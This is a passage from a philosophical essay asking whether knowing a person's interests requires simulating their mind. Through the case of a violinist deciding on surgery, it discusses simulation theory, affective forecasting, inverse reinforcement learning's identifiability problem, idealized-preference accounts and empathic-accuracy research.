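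Goldman's *In defense of the simulation theory* maintains that the theory is still a very plausible contender. He and the other simulation theorists who replied to this argument blamed the inputs. A simulation gives the right answer only if the pretend beliefs and desires match the real ones. A student in a lecture hall has not picked out a ticket and carried it around, so her simulation may work properly but start from the wrong beliefs and desires.

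The psychologist Paul Harris applied this reply to a study in which people took a test, were told that they were unusually good or bad at some task, and learned about an hour later that the results were bogus. They tended to go on believing the results. Someone reading about the study learns of the result and the deception together, so he never believes the result. Harris thought it unsurprising that such a reader can't simulate someone who did believe it.

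Stich and Nichols informally tested a handful of students by giving them the two pieces of information separately, and most still predicted wrongly. A more striking result comes from a 1973 study by Bierbrauer. Observers watched a re-enactment of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which a participant followed orders until he believed he was giving another person the maximum electric shock. They then predicted how other participants would behave, and greatly underestimated how far people would obey, even when they had played the participant's part themselves.

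A simulation theorist can still say that someone playing a part knows nobody is getting hurt. But pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so Stich and Nichols object that this excuse would protect the theory from any evidence. It would also make it puzzling that people's predictions are usually right.

*Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) describes an error that wrong inputs to a simulation don't seem to explain. A four-year-old and an adult look at a dish of red and green beads. Somebody moves a bead from the dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say red. A child who simulated the adult properly would say that he doesn't know, and one who forgot to set her own knowledge aside would say green. Saying red makes sense if the child is applying a rule like "people who don't know get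 it wrong".

Adults also err in particular directions. They usually expect others to be more rational than they are, which Saxe thinks is why famous experiments like Milgram's are so shocking. But sometimes they are too cynical. Married people in one study predicted that their spouses would claim credit for good events in the marriage and avoid blame for bad ones, though both spouses took responsibility equally for good and bad. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* explains such errors as failures to include other people's biases in the simulation. This may be right, but an observer has to know about the biases to include them, and that knowledge is a piece of theory. Saxe thinks people need a theory to set up a simulation correctly and to limit what it does.

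Only part of this dispute about how people generally predict each other applies to the violinist. On the full-information account, her interests depend on what she would conclude if she reasoned well, but most of the errors concern people who reason badly. A well-informed violinist who was thinking clearly would not value a ticket more than four times as highly because she had picked it herself, so an observer who fails to predict that effect has not missed anything about what is good for her.

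The critics of simulation are much less confident about ordinary inference. Suppose Sven believes that all Italians like pasta, and then learns that Maria is Italian. Anybody can tell that he will expect Maria to like pasta. Stich and Nichols allowed in 1995 that people might work this out by feeding Sven's premises into their own reasoning, and they took no side. According to Saxe, they later accepted a strong presumption that people simulate when their predictions about others are accurate and use something else when they are not. (Saxe disagrees. She thinks people's theories contain shortcuts precisely because the shortcuts usually work.)

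A better argument for general knowledge is that it can improve. Anyone who has read about the lottery experiment will predict correctly next time. A person who simulates benefits from reading about it only if she uses the result to correct her simulation, and then she is relying on theory. A doctor who knows how several hundred patients fared after an operation knows something she could not have learned by imagining. Statistical predictors of patients' wishes apply this kind of knowledge to choices.

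A defender of the requirement would reply that this is knowledge of averages. Some of the people who chose their own tickets presumably asked for much less than $8.67. Suppose nine in ten musicians who lost the use of a hand were glad, ten years later, to be alive. That would be strong evidence in favour of the operation, but the violinist could be the tenth, and that probably depends on the peculiarities of her thinking. The reply seems fair if the standard is knowledge, but an observer who is right nine times in ten may well give her better advice than a sister who tries to imagine being her.

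### Tracking what someone knows

An observer can also save effort by using what is already in her own head. Suppose Alice and Bob are in a room with an apple on the table. Alice could store the fact that the apple is there and also store a separate belief for Bob with the same content. Or she could store the fact once and tag it "Bob knows this". Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) examine the tagging strategy in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*. It is "factive" because a tag can only go on something true. Most research on how people understand each other has concerned beliefs and desires, and people can believe or want things that are not the case, as Foster (2026) notes in *The Pluralistic Evolution of Factive Mindreading*. But tagging appears both to track how another person understands the world and to keep this separate from one's own understanding,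 which are the essentials of a theory of mind according to *Factive theory of mind* (2021).

Suppose Alice's kitchen contains 100 objects, each in one of 16 places. Recording one object's place takes 4 bits, so Alice needs 400 bits to remember where everything is. She would need about another 400 to store Bob's complete picture of the kitchen, but only 100 to tag each object with whether Bob knows where it is, since each tag takes 1 bit. With 1,024 possible places, her own record and a copy for Bob would take 1,000 bits each, while the tags would still take 100 in total.

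Quillien and Taylor-Davies wanted to know when it is worthwhile to save memory in this way. In their model, somebody places an item in one of three boxes. With probability 0.2, an actor sees where it goes. Then, with probability 0.05, the item moves to a randomly chosen box without the actor seeing. The actor looks for the item, and an observer who has seen everything predicts which box the actor will open.

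The observer has limited capacity, so she has to compress what she has seen into a summary. Quillien and Taylor-Davies look for the summary that adds most to her predictions of the actor's choice, given that she already knows where the item is, without exceeding her capacity. Formally, they maximise I(Y; Z | S) while keeping I(X; Z) at or below a limit C, where X is what she has seen, Z is the summary, S is the item's true location and Y is the actor's choice. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

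For an observer with low capacity, the best strategy was to track whether the actor knew where the item was and ignore where the actor thought it was. This observer predicted correctly for actors who knew and for actors who had seen nothing. She did badly when the actor had a false belief, because she had only noted that the actor didn't know, and so expected the actor to open almost any box. She made the same mistake if the item left its box and came back while the actor wasn't looking. She stopped counting the actor as knowing when the item moved, and had no way to reverse this when it returned. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques make this mistake too.

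False beliefs arise at most 1% of the time in this setting, so the mistakes matter little. When false beliefs were rare, even observers with plenty of capacity used tags by default and stored the content of a belief only when a tag would have given the wrong prediction. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suggest that human adults may do the same, citing studies in which people judged what someone knows at least as fast as what someone believes. The strategy depends on the observer already having the facts. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies removed this advantage from the model, tagging was no longer the best strategy.

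In Yudkowsky's boxes example, an observer who uses only tags can identify Fred's interest without being able to predict his choice. She records that Fred doesn't know where the diamond is. She can't tell which box he will ask for, but she knows that he wants the diamond and where it is, so she can give it to him. Many ordinary kindnesses work the same way, such as telling somebody that their train leaves from a different platform. The helper only needs to know what the person is trying to do and notice that they lack a fact.

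A defender of the requirement would point out that this observer was given Fred's goal. Quillien and Taylor-Davies leave goals and desires to future work, and every actor in their model wants the item. The violinist's sister knows most of the facts the violinist knows and could tag them accurately, but would still not know how much playing is worth to the violinist.

Quillien and Taylor-Davies also think people may save effort by assuming that others share their concepts, so that Alice takes Bob's concept of an apple to be the same as hers. This is harmless for apples, but if the sister assumes that "giving up the violin" means to the violinist what it would mean to her, she misunderstands what makes the decision hard.

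### Asking

The obvious way to find out what someone wants is to ask. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument for trusting the answer: with respect to their own feelings and circumstances, the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else". Mill adds that people care more than anyone else does about how their own lives go, so they have the strongest motive to get it right. Outsiders, he argues, must rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, may be misapplied to the individual. Defenders of simulation make this same objection to relying on general knowledge.

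Mill thought people could be mistaken about what they were doing. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought others may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that he will fall, they should warn him and let him decide. The bridge is another case of a missing fact, like Fred's diamond. Mill leaves everything else to the person, but his conclusion is about when others may interfere, and a person can have the right to decide without being the one who knows best.

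Another reason to ask the violinist is that her own brain already runs her reasoning, with all of her memories and no copying errors. If the requirement is only that somebody runs the reasoning, then asking her meets it, and humans can know each other's interests whenever they can talk. If the observer has to run the reasoning, then asking looks like a counterexample to the requirement, since people seem to learn from each other's answers all the time.

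The way out is to deny that the answer is reliable, and quite a lot of evidence supports this. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested how well people predict their own feelings. They asked assistant professors how happy they would be after a decision about tenure, which gives an academic a permanent job. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for the first five years. But former assistant professors who had been refused tenure in the previous five years were not significantly less happy than those who had got it. Gilbert and Wilson think people overlook how well they will rationalise a disappointment, and focus on one event while forgetting everything else that will be going on in their lives.

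The tenure study compared different people, so it doesn't show that any particular professor was wrong. Researchers also dispute the size of the effect. Levine and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of it comes from the questions. People asked to predict their feelings tend to predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. Gilbert and Wilson defended their conclusion, and the tendency to overestimate is probably real in some form. This suggests that the violinist may be overestimating how miserable she would be without playing.

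Mill can accept that people make mistakes about themselves, however, because he needs only that everyone else does worse. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, made this comparison for personality. In her study, 165 participants rated themselves, four friends and up to four strangers rated each participant, and the participants then took a set of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, while friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups did about equally well on traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness. Vazire's explanation is that anxiety is hard to see from outside, and that people find it hard to be objective about traits they very much want to have, such as intelligence.

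If that pattern carries over, the violinist is the best judge of how frightened she is, while her friends may know better than she does whether she would be a good teacher. But traits are different from interests, and nobody in the study had to judge what would be good for anyone.

Like the shoppers with the identical garments, people are also worse than they think at explaining why they do things. Saxe recalls that in the late 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem found that people explaining their own actions made the same errors as observers who had only read about those actions. He took this to mean that everybody uses a theory to explain behaviour, including their own behaviour. If so, the violinist may have privileged access to her fear but no special insight into whether that fear is why she refuses.

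This evidence weakens the argument for asking, but it gives little support to simulation. When the violinist tries to picture her life after the operation, she is running her own mind on imagined inputs, and nobody could have a better model of her. If her forecast is wrong, a perfect copy of her making the same forecast this week would be wrong in the same way. A defender of simulation would have to simulate the years after the operation instead.

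Asking someone who has had an experience may be easier than simulating it. Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, and could imagine the date. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately, although people believed that the profile would be more useful. A five-minute date is very different from losing a career, but the result suggests that the violinist might learn more about her future from a former cellist with a damaged hand than from another night of trying to imagine it.

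### What is left for simulation

Each of these ways of knowing is enough for a different range of decisions. A list of goods is enough when one option is at least as good as the others in every respect, as with the burst appendix. General knowledge is enough when people hardly differ, and it is a strong guide when many others have already lived with the result. Tracking what someone knows is enough when their goal is obvious and they are only missing a fact. Asking works for by far the most decisions, including matters of taste that no outsider could guess, as long as the person can answer and has some experience of the options.

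That leaves decisions that require a choice between important goods, depend on something peculiar to the person, and lead to circumstances the person has never experienced. It also leaves decisions that depend on a person's particular values when that person is unconscious or otherwise unable to answer. These are probably a small share of all decisions, but they include many of those on which people most want help. The violinist's decision is one of them, though even there her sister could combine the methods to narrow what is unknown. She could tell the violinist about the teaching job, find two or three former players for her to talk to, and ask her again at the end of the week. Nobody would know by then how much the violinist would come to care about a life she doesn't yet care about, and a simulation would have to supply that.

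## Whether a perfect simulation would reveal someone's interests

Suppose a machine could simulate the violinist's mind perfectly, under any conditions and for any length of time. Her surgeons could find out what she would do if she knew about the teaching job, or if she had already lived for ten years without playing. They might still not know what is good for her. People often fail to do what would serve their own values, so somebody has to decide which parts of her simulated behaviour express her values and which are mistakes. The surgeons would also have to choose which version of her to simulate, because calmer, older and better informed versions might disagree with each other.

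### One choice, four explanations

Some AI researchers hope that machines can learn what people value by watching their behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this cannot work without extra assumptions, even if the observer knows everything a person would do.

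The argument uses three terms. A policy is a complete list of what someone would do in every situation. A reward function gives a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner is whatever turns the person's values into actions, including all their reasoning, biases and lapses. The planner p, applied to the reward function R, gives the policy π, written p(R) = π. Someone with a perfect simulation of the violinist knows π exactly and wants to find R.

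The trouble is that many different pairs of planner and reward function give the same policy. Here are four explanations of the violinist's refusal, with invented numbers:

| Explanation | Value to her of refusing | Value to her of the operation | How she chooses | What would be better for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and has reward function R | 0.7 | 0.2 | Takes the higher number | Refusing |
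| She is anti-rational and has reward function −R | −0.7 | −0.2 | Takes the lower number | The operation |
| She ignores her values | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the numbers are | Neither |
| She is frightened | 0.3 | 0.6 | Takes the higher number, after fear lowers the operation by 0.5 | The operation |

She refuses in every case. The anti-rational violinist always does what she values least, which is absurd but consistent with her refusal. The frightened violinist is the one her surgeons would worry about. She values the operation at 0.6 and refusing at 0.3, but fear lowers the operation's figure to 0.1, so she refuses.

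Watching her make more decisions doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy regardless of the reward function. So no amount of behaviour alone can rule out any set of values.

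Even a cautious helper could not guarantee her a small loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: for any plan the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half that of the worst possible mistake. The table shows why. If R is right, she loses nothing by refusing and 0.5 by having the operation, the difference between 0.7 and 0.2. If −R is right, the losses are reversed. Any plan's losses under R and −R therefore add up to 0.5, so the best guarantee comes from tossing a coin, which gives an average loss of 0.25 in either case.

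### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Scientists have a similar problem, since endlessly many theories fit any set of observations, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple theories doesn't rule out the anti-rational violinist.

They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose somebody has found the shortest program that describes any planner and reward function matching the violinist's policy. They can turn it into a program for the violinist who ignores her values:

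1. Apply the planner to the reward function, which gives her policy. This adds very little to the program.
2. Define a new planner that always gives this policy, and set every reward to zero. This also adds very little.

So the explanation on which she values nothing is almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. The explanation on which she is anti-rational is even easier to construct, because it differs from the rational one by two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward function. We therefore cannot determine whether she values playing or hates it by choosing the simplest explanation.

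Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than these silly ones, because it has to describe her biases in detail, including how strong each one is. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's values would have to say how much of each price was due to the digits. They argue that the reasonable explanation is longer but can't prove it, because a proof would need an exact definition of a reasonable explanation, and anyone who had that would probably have solved the problem already.

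The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation of the violinist is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which seems fair, since nobody could design one without already knowing the answer. An introductory note to Armstrong's post about the result adds that the proof doesn't clearly apply to the ways machine learning researchers favour simple models, although it suggests that those would fail too.

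### Looking inside

A simulation includes the steps of the violinist's reasoning as well as her behaviour, and one might hope that those steps would show what she values.

Armstrong gives an example in which a perfect simulation would not reveal an agent's interests. The agent can press two buttons, and an outsider controls a third. The agent's entire program is to press the left button repeatedly, switch to the right one if the outsider presses the third, and switch back if the outsider presses it again. An observer who has read the whole program still can't tell which of three interpretations is correct. The agent may want to press the left button, in which case the outsider's intervention is like forced brain surgery. It may want to press the right button, in which case the outsider frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the outsider may change which button the agent enjoys pressing.

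One reader replied that biology could settle the question. If the outsider's intervention made the agent less able to survive and reproduce, it was probably damage. But this is an extra assumption, and a bad one in the violinist's case. If her love of playing led her to refuse a life-saving operation, this test would count that love as damage.

The agent in this example may be too simple to be a fair test of whether simulation can reveal interests. The violinist's thinking has many more parts, and some of them look like weighing one thing against another. An observer who saw this could reasonably dismiss the idea that she ignores her values. It is much harder to tell whether she is choosing rationally or fear is distorting her choice. Suppose the simulation shows that when she pictures the operating theatre, her heart races and she stops thinking about teaching. These steps could come from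 a bias that hides her real values from her, but they would also fit if she cares a great deal about not having anyone cut into her arm, in which case the fear reflects one of her values.

### What people assume about each other

People often infer what others want from what they do. If a man runs for a bus and misses it, everybody assumes that he wanted to catch it, not that he wanted to miss it and succeeded. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgments, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and think that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

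This is a good reply to anyone who takes the result to show that nobody can know what another person values. But it means that an observer needs the assumptions as well as a model of the person. The violinist's sister, who has the assumptions but only a rough model of the violinist, may know more about her interests than a machine with a perfect model and no assumptions.

It might seem easy to give the machine a few obvious ones. In a discussion under Armstrong's post, a reader points out that he picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich rather than stabbing himself, which is enough to reject the idea that he is anti-rational. Armstrong answers that an example like this supplies at most one bit of information, and that a vast number of wrong reward functions remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Another suggestion is to assume that people are at least better than chance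 at getting what they want. But people may be making the future worse in ways that nobody understands yet. A machine with this assumption would conclude that they want the worse future. (Armstrong says he wants to make the method work, and that most of his research has gone into spelling out the assumptions.)

The assumptions also differ from person to person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambling, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order in which questions are asked, so the violinist's opinion won't always settle which of her reactions are mistakes.

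This makes a big difference to whether a mother who would rather die than stop playing is devoted to her art or ill, though it makes none to the man who missed his bus. People learn to judge each other in familiar situations, so their shared assumptions are probably most reliable there, and they have no practice in judging a woman who has lived through several simulated futures.

### Predicting choices in new conditions

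Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an observer can already see how well each of an AI system's decisions serves its goal, and ask whether this is enough to predict what the system will do when conditions change. The surgeons have a similar question about the violinist, since they want to know what she would decide with beliefs she has never held.

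Their main theorem has three conditions. The agent must choose whatever it expects to give the highest utility. Its beliefs about the effects of each decision must match the real effects in the conditions where the observer has watched it, which they call grounding. And the observer must have data on its utility, which runs from 0 to 1. Then someone changes the conditions by fixing a variable Z at a value z. The theorem gives the exact circumstances in which the observer can rule out at least one decision. When the observer has no other information about the situation, decision d rules out decision d* if

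E(Y | z, d) × P(z | d) > E(Y | z, d*) × P(z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*).

Here Y is utility, E is an average and P is a probability, all taken from the original data. The left side is the worst that d could do under the new conditions, if it gave zero utility in all the cases where Z did not have the value z on its own. The right side is the best that d* could do, if it gave perfect utility in those cases. If the left side is greater, the agent will not choose d*. Otherwise, some set of beliefs that fits all the data would lead the agent to choose d*.

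In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Patients who have that level and also do well make up 40% of those given A and 20% of those given B. The AI then has to treat people who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. The data don't show how the other 60% of patients would do at that level, so A could help anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and B anywhere from 20% to 80%. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit the data equally well. In one, A would help 80% of the new patients and B would help 20%, while in the other, A would help 40% and B would help 80%.

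Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. But if the agent learns only that something about Z will change, and not how, the observer can't rule anything out. The same is true if the agent is pursuing a goal of its own that has no known connection to the utility in the data.

People meet these conditions poorly. They don't reliably maximise anything, many of their beliefs are false, and nobody has a record of their utility. So the theorem doesn't apply directly to the violinist, but she is unlikely to be easier to predict than an agent that meets all three.

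The theorem limits what an observer can learn from past behaviour, so it gives some support to the simulation requirement. Two sets of beliefs can fit everything an agent has done and still lead to opposite choices in future. A model that reproduced the agent's actual beliefs would avoid this ambiguity. But it would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which arises even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

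### Which violinist to run

Suppose everybody agreed on how to tell the violinist's values from her mistakes. The machine could then simulate both of her futures with perfect accuracy. In one, she has the operation and hates the first year, but by fifty she cares about her pupils more than she ever cared about performing, and she is glad she agreed. In the other, she refuses, plays for eighteen months, and dies certain she was right.

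In a 1994 paper, Sobel raised four objections to the full-information account. Muehlhauser and Williamson explain them and ask whether they also threaten Yudkowsky's proposal. The first objection, that there are too many voices, is about cases like this. A person's outlook changes over time, so what she would want if fully informed depends on when she gets the information. The surgeons could listen to only one version, but it is hard to see why they should choose the violinist at fifty rather than at forty-two. They could combine the versions, but then they would need to know how much one version's strong preference counts against another's, which is as hard as comparing the preferences of different people. Or they could hope that all the fully informed versions will agree, but they would need a reason to expect this.

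Two more objections concern how anyone could become fully informed. Sobel claims that people can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has taught for ten years would not experience a last year of concerts as the violinist would now. He thinks the best solution would be to have the informed self live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember all of them at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. By the end, the informed self may have changed too much to judge what those lives were like for the woman who lived them. The process might also drive her mad. One could require her to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the violinist to speak for her would go mad.

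Finally, the informed self might decide that the real person would be better off dead. Someone who had experienced a nearly perfect existence might see an ordinary life the way we might see our own after severe brain damage. She would be judging that life by how far it falls short of her own, even though it might still be well worth living.

Some of this seems to assume that the informed self is an ordinary person under terrible strain. A programmer could presumably build a simulated adviser that remembers a thousand lives calmly and is never contemptuous. But each such change makes the adviser less like the violinist, so it is less clear why its preferences should determine what is good for her.

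### Whether the informed self speaks for her

According to Norlin's review, Rosati has roughly this worry. She thinks that what is good for a person must connect with something the person cares about, and that the informed self may care about different things. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to fully understand how this makes them feel. But if she lacks empathy, she may not be moved by what her informed self wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would.

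Rosati also doubts that the idea of such an adviser makes sense. You can easily compare liquorice ice cream with peach, because eating one doesn't change your tastes. But someone who chooses between a life of close attention to other people and a life of ignoring them is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

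Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that whether real people would care what their adviser wanted is an empirical question. He also points out that her objections apply only if being fully informed means knowing everything about the options. If it means knowing everything the person can know, Rosati might accept the account. She herself writes about what people care about when they are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

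That weaker standard would make the account more plausible, but it would weaken the case for simulation, because the violinist could come close to meeting it herself with a few good nights' sleep and some long conversations with former players. Loeb, who largely agrees with Sobel, sees a different problem with limiting the information. If only the science of her day counts, what is good for her would depend implausibly on when she lives. But he also thinks learning everything could take a person many lifetimes.

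### Why anyone should idealize

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why full-information theorists appeal to the desires a person would have if she were fully informed, rather than to her actual desires. If a person's desires make things good for her, the natural view is that her actual desires do this, but that view gives badly wrong answers. Informed desires give better answers. The obvious reason to consult them is that they are a more reliable guide to what was already good for her, just as we check a watch's battery because a working watch is a more reliable guide to the time. But theorists who give that reason have given up the claim that desires make things good. Sobel replied to Enoch in 2009.

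Enoch considers other reasons and rejects most of them. One is that informed desires give the right answers, but he thinks many theories could do that, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Another is that people already idealize when they wonder what is good for them, for instance by trying to picture an option more vividly. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume there is an independent truth to find. He does accept that a theorist can call ordinary thinking about value partly confused and offer informed desires as an improved replacement for it.

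Sobel replies that Enoch has overlooked the most obvious reason, which is that people need information to have desires about the real options. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between flavours, taste each one when equally hungry, and change the order in case toothpaste spoils the first taste. She does this to make sure she is responding to the ice cream, and she needn't assume that there is a right answer apart from her liking. The people who design such a test needn't know which flavour will win, and often take care not to. Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to guarantee particular answers would be unlikely to choose a theory whose answers are so hard to work out.

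This seems to me a good answer to Enoch, but it doesn't tell the surgeons which version of the violinist to simulate. The ice cream example works because tasting a flavour doesn't change the taster, whereas Rosati says that choosing a life does change the person who chooses it. The woman who taught and the woman who died playing each accurately understood the life she chose. If accuracy is the only reason for idealizing, both have the same authority.

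### A parliament of versions

Muehlhauser and Williamson, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggest that a machine could simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would sit in a parliament, where they could vote on her options and trade with each other.

A parliament of these versions would deal with the problem of too many voices by combining them. It would also avoid the problems about amnesia, because no version has to live more than one life. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that it may not help if the versions come to think the real person would be better off dead. If some lives have to be lived to be judged, no member can compare all of them, so the members may get the value of some things wrong. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this might defeat a definition of what is good for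 someone, but not a method that only needs to be accurate enough to be useful.

The result also depends on how seats are assigned. They give the example that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, choosing members at random would produce a vote by the mad. For the violinist, suppose every version votes for her own path. If each path gets one seat, the vote is tied. If each year of life gets one seat, the path with the operation might have forty seats and the other path two. There are decent arguments for both rules. The operation path contains far more of her life, but giving it more seats for that reason comes close to assuming that a longer life is better, which is what she is trying to decide. Trading could help a little, though she would still have to choose whether to have the operation. For example, the versions who had it might agree to delay it so that she could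 record the Brahms sonatas first.

### Choosing the procedure

Every other way of idealizing her needs rules too, and it is hard to find a neutral place to get them.

Giving her all the relevant information doesn't obviously favour either side, but she has to learn it in some order. If she first spends a month with former players who have built good lives, she may later hear a recording of her last concert as a fond memory. If she starts with the recording, she may find those players' contentment sad. The two versions of her end up with the same information but may want different things. A more basic worry is that if everything she knows now doesn't settle how much playing is worth compared with years with her daughter, it isn't clear why more knowledge would.

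The surgeons could use her own opinion about how to reflect, but she may have more than one. She might think that people decide best when they are calm, and also that nobody should decide about music without holding an instrument. Her opinion could also be a bad one. The young monk who has no conception of life outside the monastery might approve only of reflection that his abbot guides, and then he would never find out what he was missing.

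The seemingly better option of using the procedure she would approve of after proper reflection is circular until someone defines proper reflection. Almost any procedure can pass this test. For example, a drug that made her care only about survival would also make her approve of taking the drug.

The choice of procedure may not matter much, because nearly all sensible procedures may give the same answer. Many people who hold the full-information account probably expect this, but it is a prediction about how human minds develop, and nobody has been able to test it. If it is false, there seems to be no reason to treat any one procedure's answer as the right one, and someone who picks a procedure is partly deciding what will be good for the violinist.

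### Options she has no concept of

The violinist can understand both of her options in outline. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers what happens when the person can't. It is about AI that is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines people whose purpose is to do what ants want, and writes short memoirs from their point of view.

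In one memoir, the people get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on huge farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants would hate this if they could grasp the idea of an anteater farm, but they can't. In another, the people may only do things the ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies die.

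The seventh memoir is the closest to simulation. The people in it try to do what the ants would want if the ants understood everything humans do. After some controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster. The memoir's writer is a spaceship engineer who hasn't had time to read all the competing theories.

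Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what the ants would want here, because an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own opinion of what is good for ants, which would depend little on what the ants think or want.

The comparison may be too pessimistic about humans. People can learn from each other through language, and someone who had never heard of a computer could come to understand one after enough teaching. Conitzer considers this reply but isn't confident that humans could learn to understand everything important. If a person could never understand certain options, better simulation wouldn't help with those options, because a faithful simulation of that person couldn't understand them either, and a simulation that could would not be of that person.

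### Where the versions agree

Simulation could therefore be necessary for knowing the violinist's interests but not sufficient. Even with a faster computer, the surgeons would still need assumptions about which of her reactions are mistakes and a reason to listen to some versions of her rather than others.

They could still look for conclusions that hold however they make those choices. If the calm violinist, the older one, the one who taught and the one who refused all want the same thing, it matters much less which of them has the most authority. These conclusions needn't be obvious beforehand. For example, nearly every version might come to think she was wrong to believe that her daughter would lose respect for her if she stopped playing. That could change the violinist's decision, and neither she nor her sister may be able to see it this week. An observer who found such agreement would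 still be assuming that the sensible versions are somewhere among those included, but that is a fairly weak assumption.

On other questions, the simulated versions of the violinist might still disagree, however long the simulation ran. A full-information theorist could then say that neither option is better for her, so the simulation would not have failed to reveal anything. Even that might be useful for her to know, because she could stop looking for the right answer and decide which of the two women she would rather be.

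## How well humans can simulate each other

Nobody has measured how well people know each other's interests, because there is no answer key to check their guesses against. Researchers have instead tested whether people can guess what someone else is thinking, what they like and believe, and which medical treatment they would choose. People do better than chance on most of these tests, but usually much worse than they expect, and sometimes a crude rule does just as well as they do.

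### Following someone's thoughts

One of these tests comes fairly close to measuring simulation, because it checks whether an observer can follow what goes through another person's mind along the way. The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed it in the early 1990s to measure what they called empathic accuracy. It has four steps:

1. Two people talk while a camera records them.
2. One of them, the target, watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes it down.
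3. The other person watches the same recording, which pauses at the same points, and writes down what they think the target was thinking or feeling.
4. Judges compare each guess with the target's own note. They give 0 points if the content is different, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same.

The score is the percentage of possible points that the observer earns. If a target wrote down 30 thoughts, an observer could earn up to 60 points. A score of 20% would be 12 points, which the observer could get by guessing six thoughts correctly or coming close on twelve, and missing the rest.

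Ickes has put average empathic accuracy at about 20% for strangers and up to about 35% for close friends and married couples, and says hardly anyone scores above 60%. Couples don't always do better than strangers. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, a study of how partners behave in conflict, men averaged 20.33% when inferring their partners' thoughts. Scores from different conversations aren't strictly comparable, and people may read each other less accurately when they are arguing.

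These are low scores for people who could hear every word. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* compares the observer's task to piecing together a film running in the other person's head, and most observers seem to miss most of what that person is thinking. But thoughts in a casual conversation jump around. Someone might think about the other person's shoes and then about lunch, and an observer could not reason from one to the other. If Heal is right that people follow each other by thinking about the same subject, observers should do better when the target is working through a problem. The method may therefore understate how well the violinist's sister could follow her reasoning about the operation.

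The method also measures how accurately an observer infers someone's thoughts, which is quite different from knowing that person's interests. Some researchers now prefer "inferential accuracy" to "empathic accuracy", because "empathic" suggests that the observer will use the insight kindly. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who reads an opponent's thoughts to take his money. The player might score very well without knowing whether gambling is in the opponent's interests.

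### Trying harder to imagine

Most people believe they can understand someone better by putting themselves in that person's place. For *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described some tests of understanding to 336 people, and about two-thirds predicted that participants who did this would score higher. The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In each, they told some participants to imagine being the other person and gave a control group the same task without that instruction.

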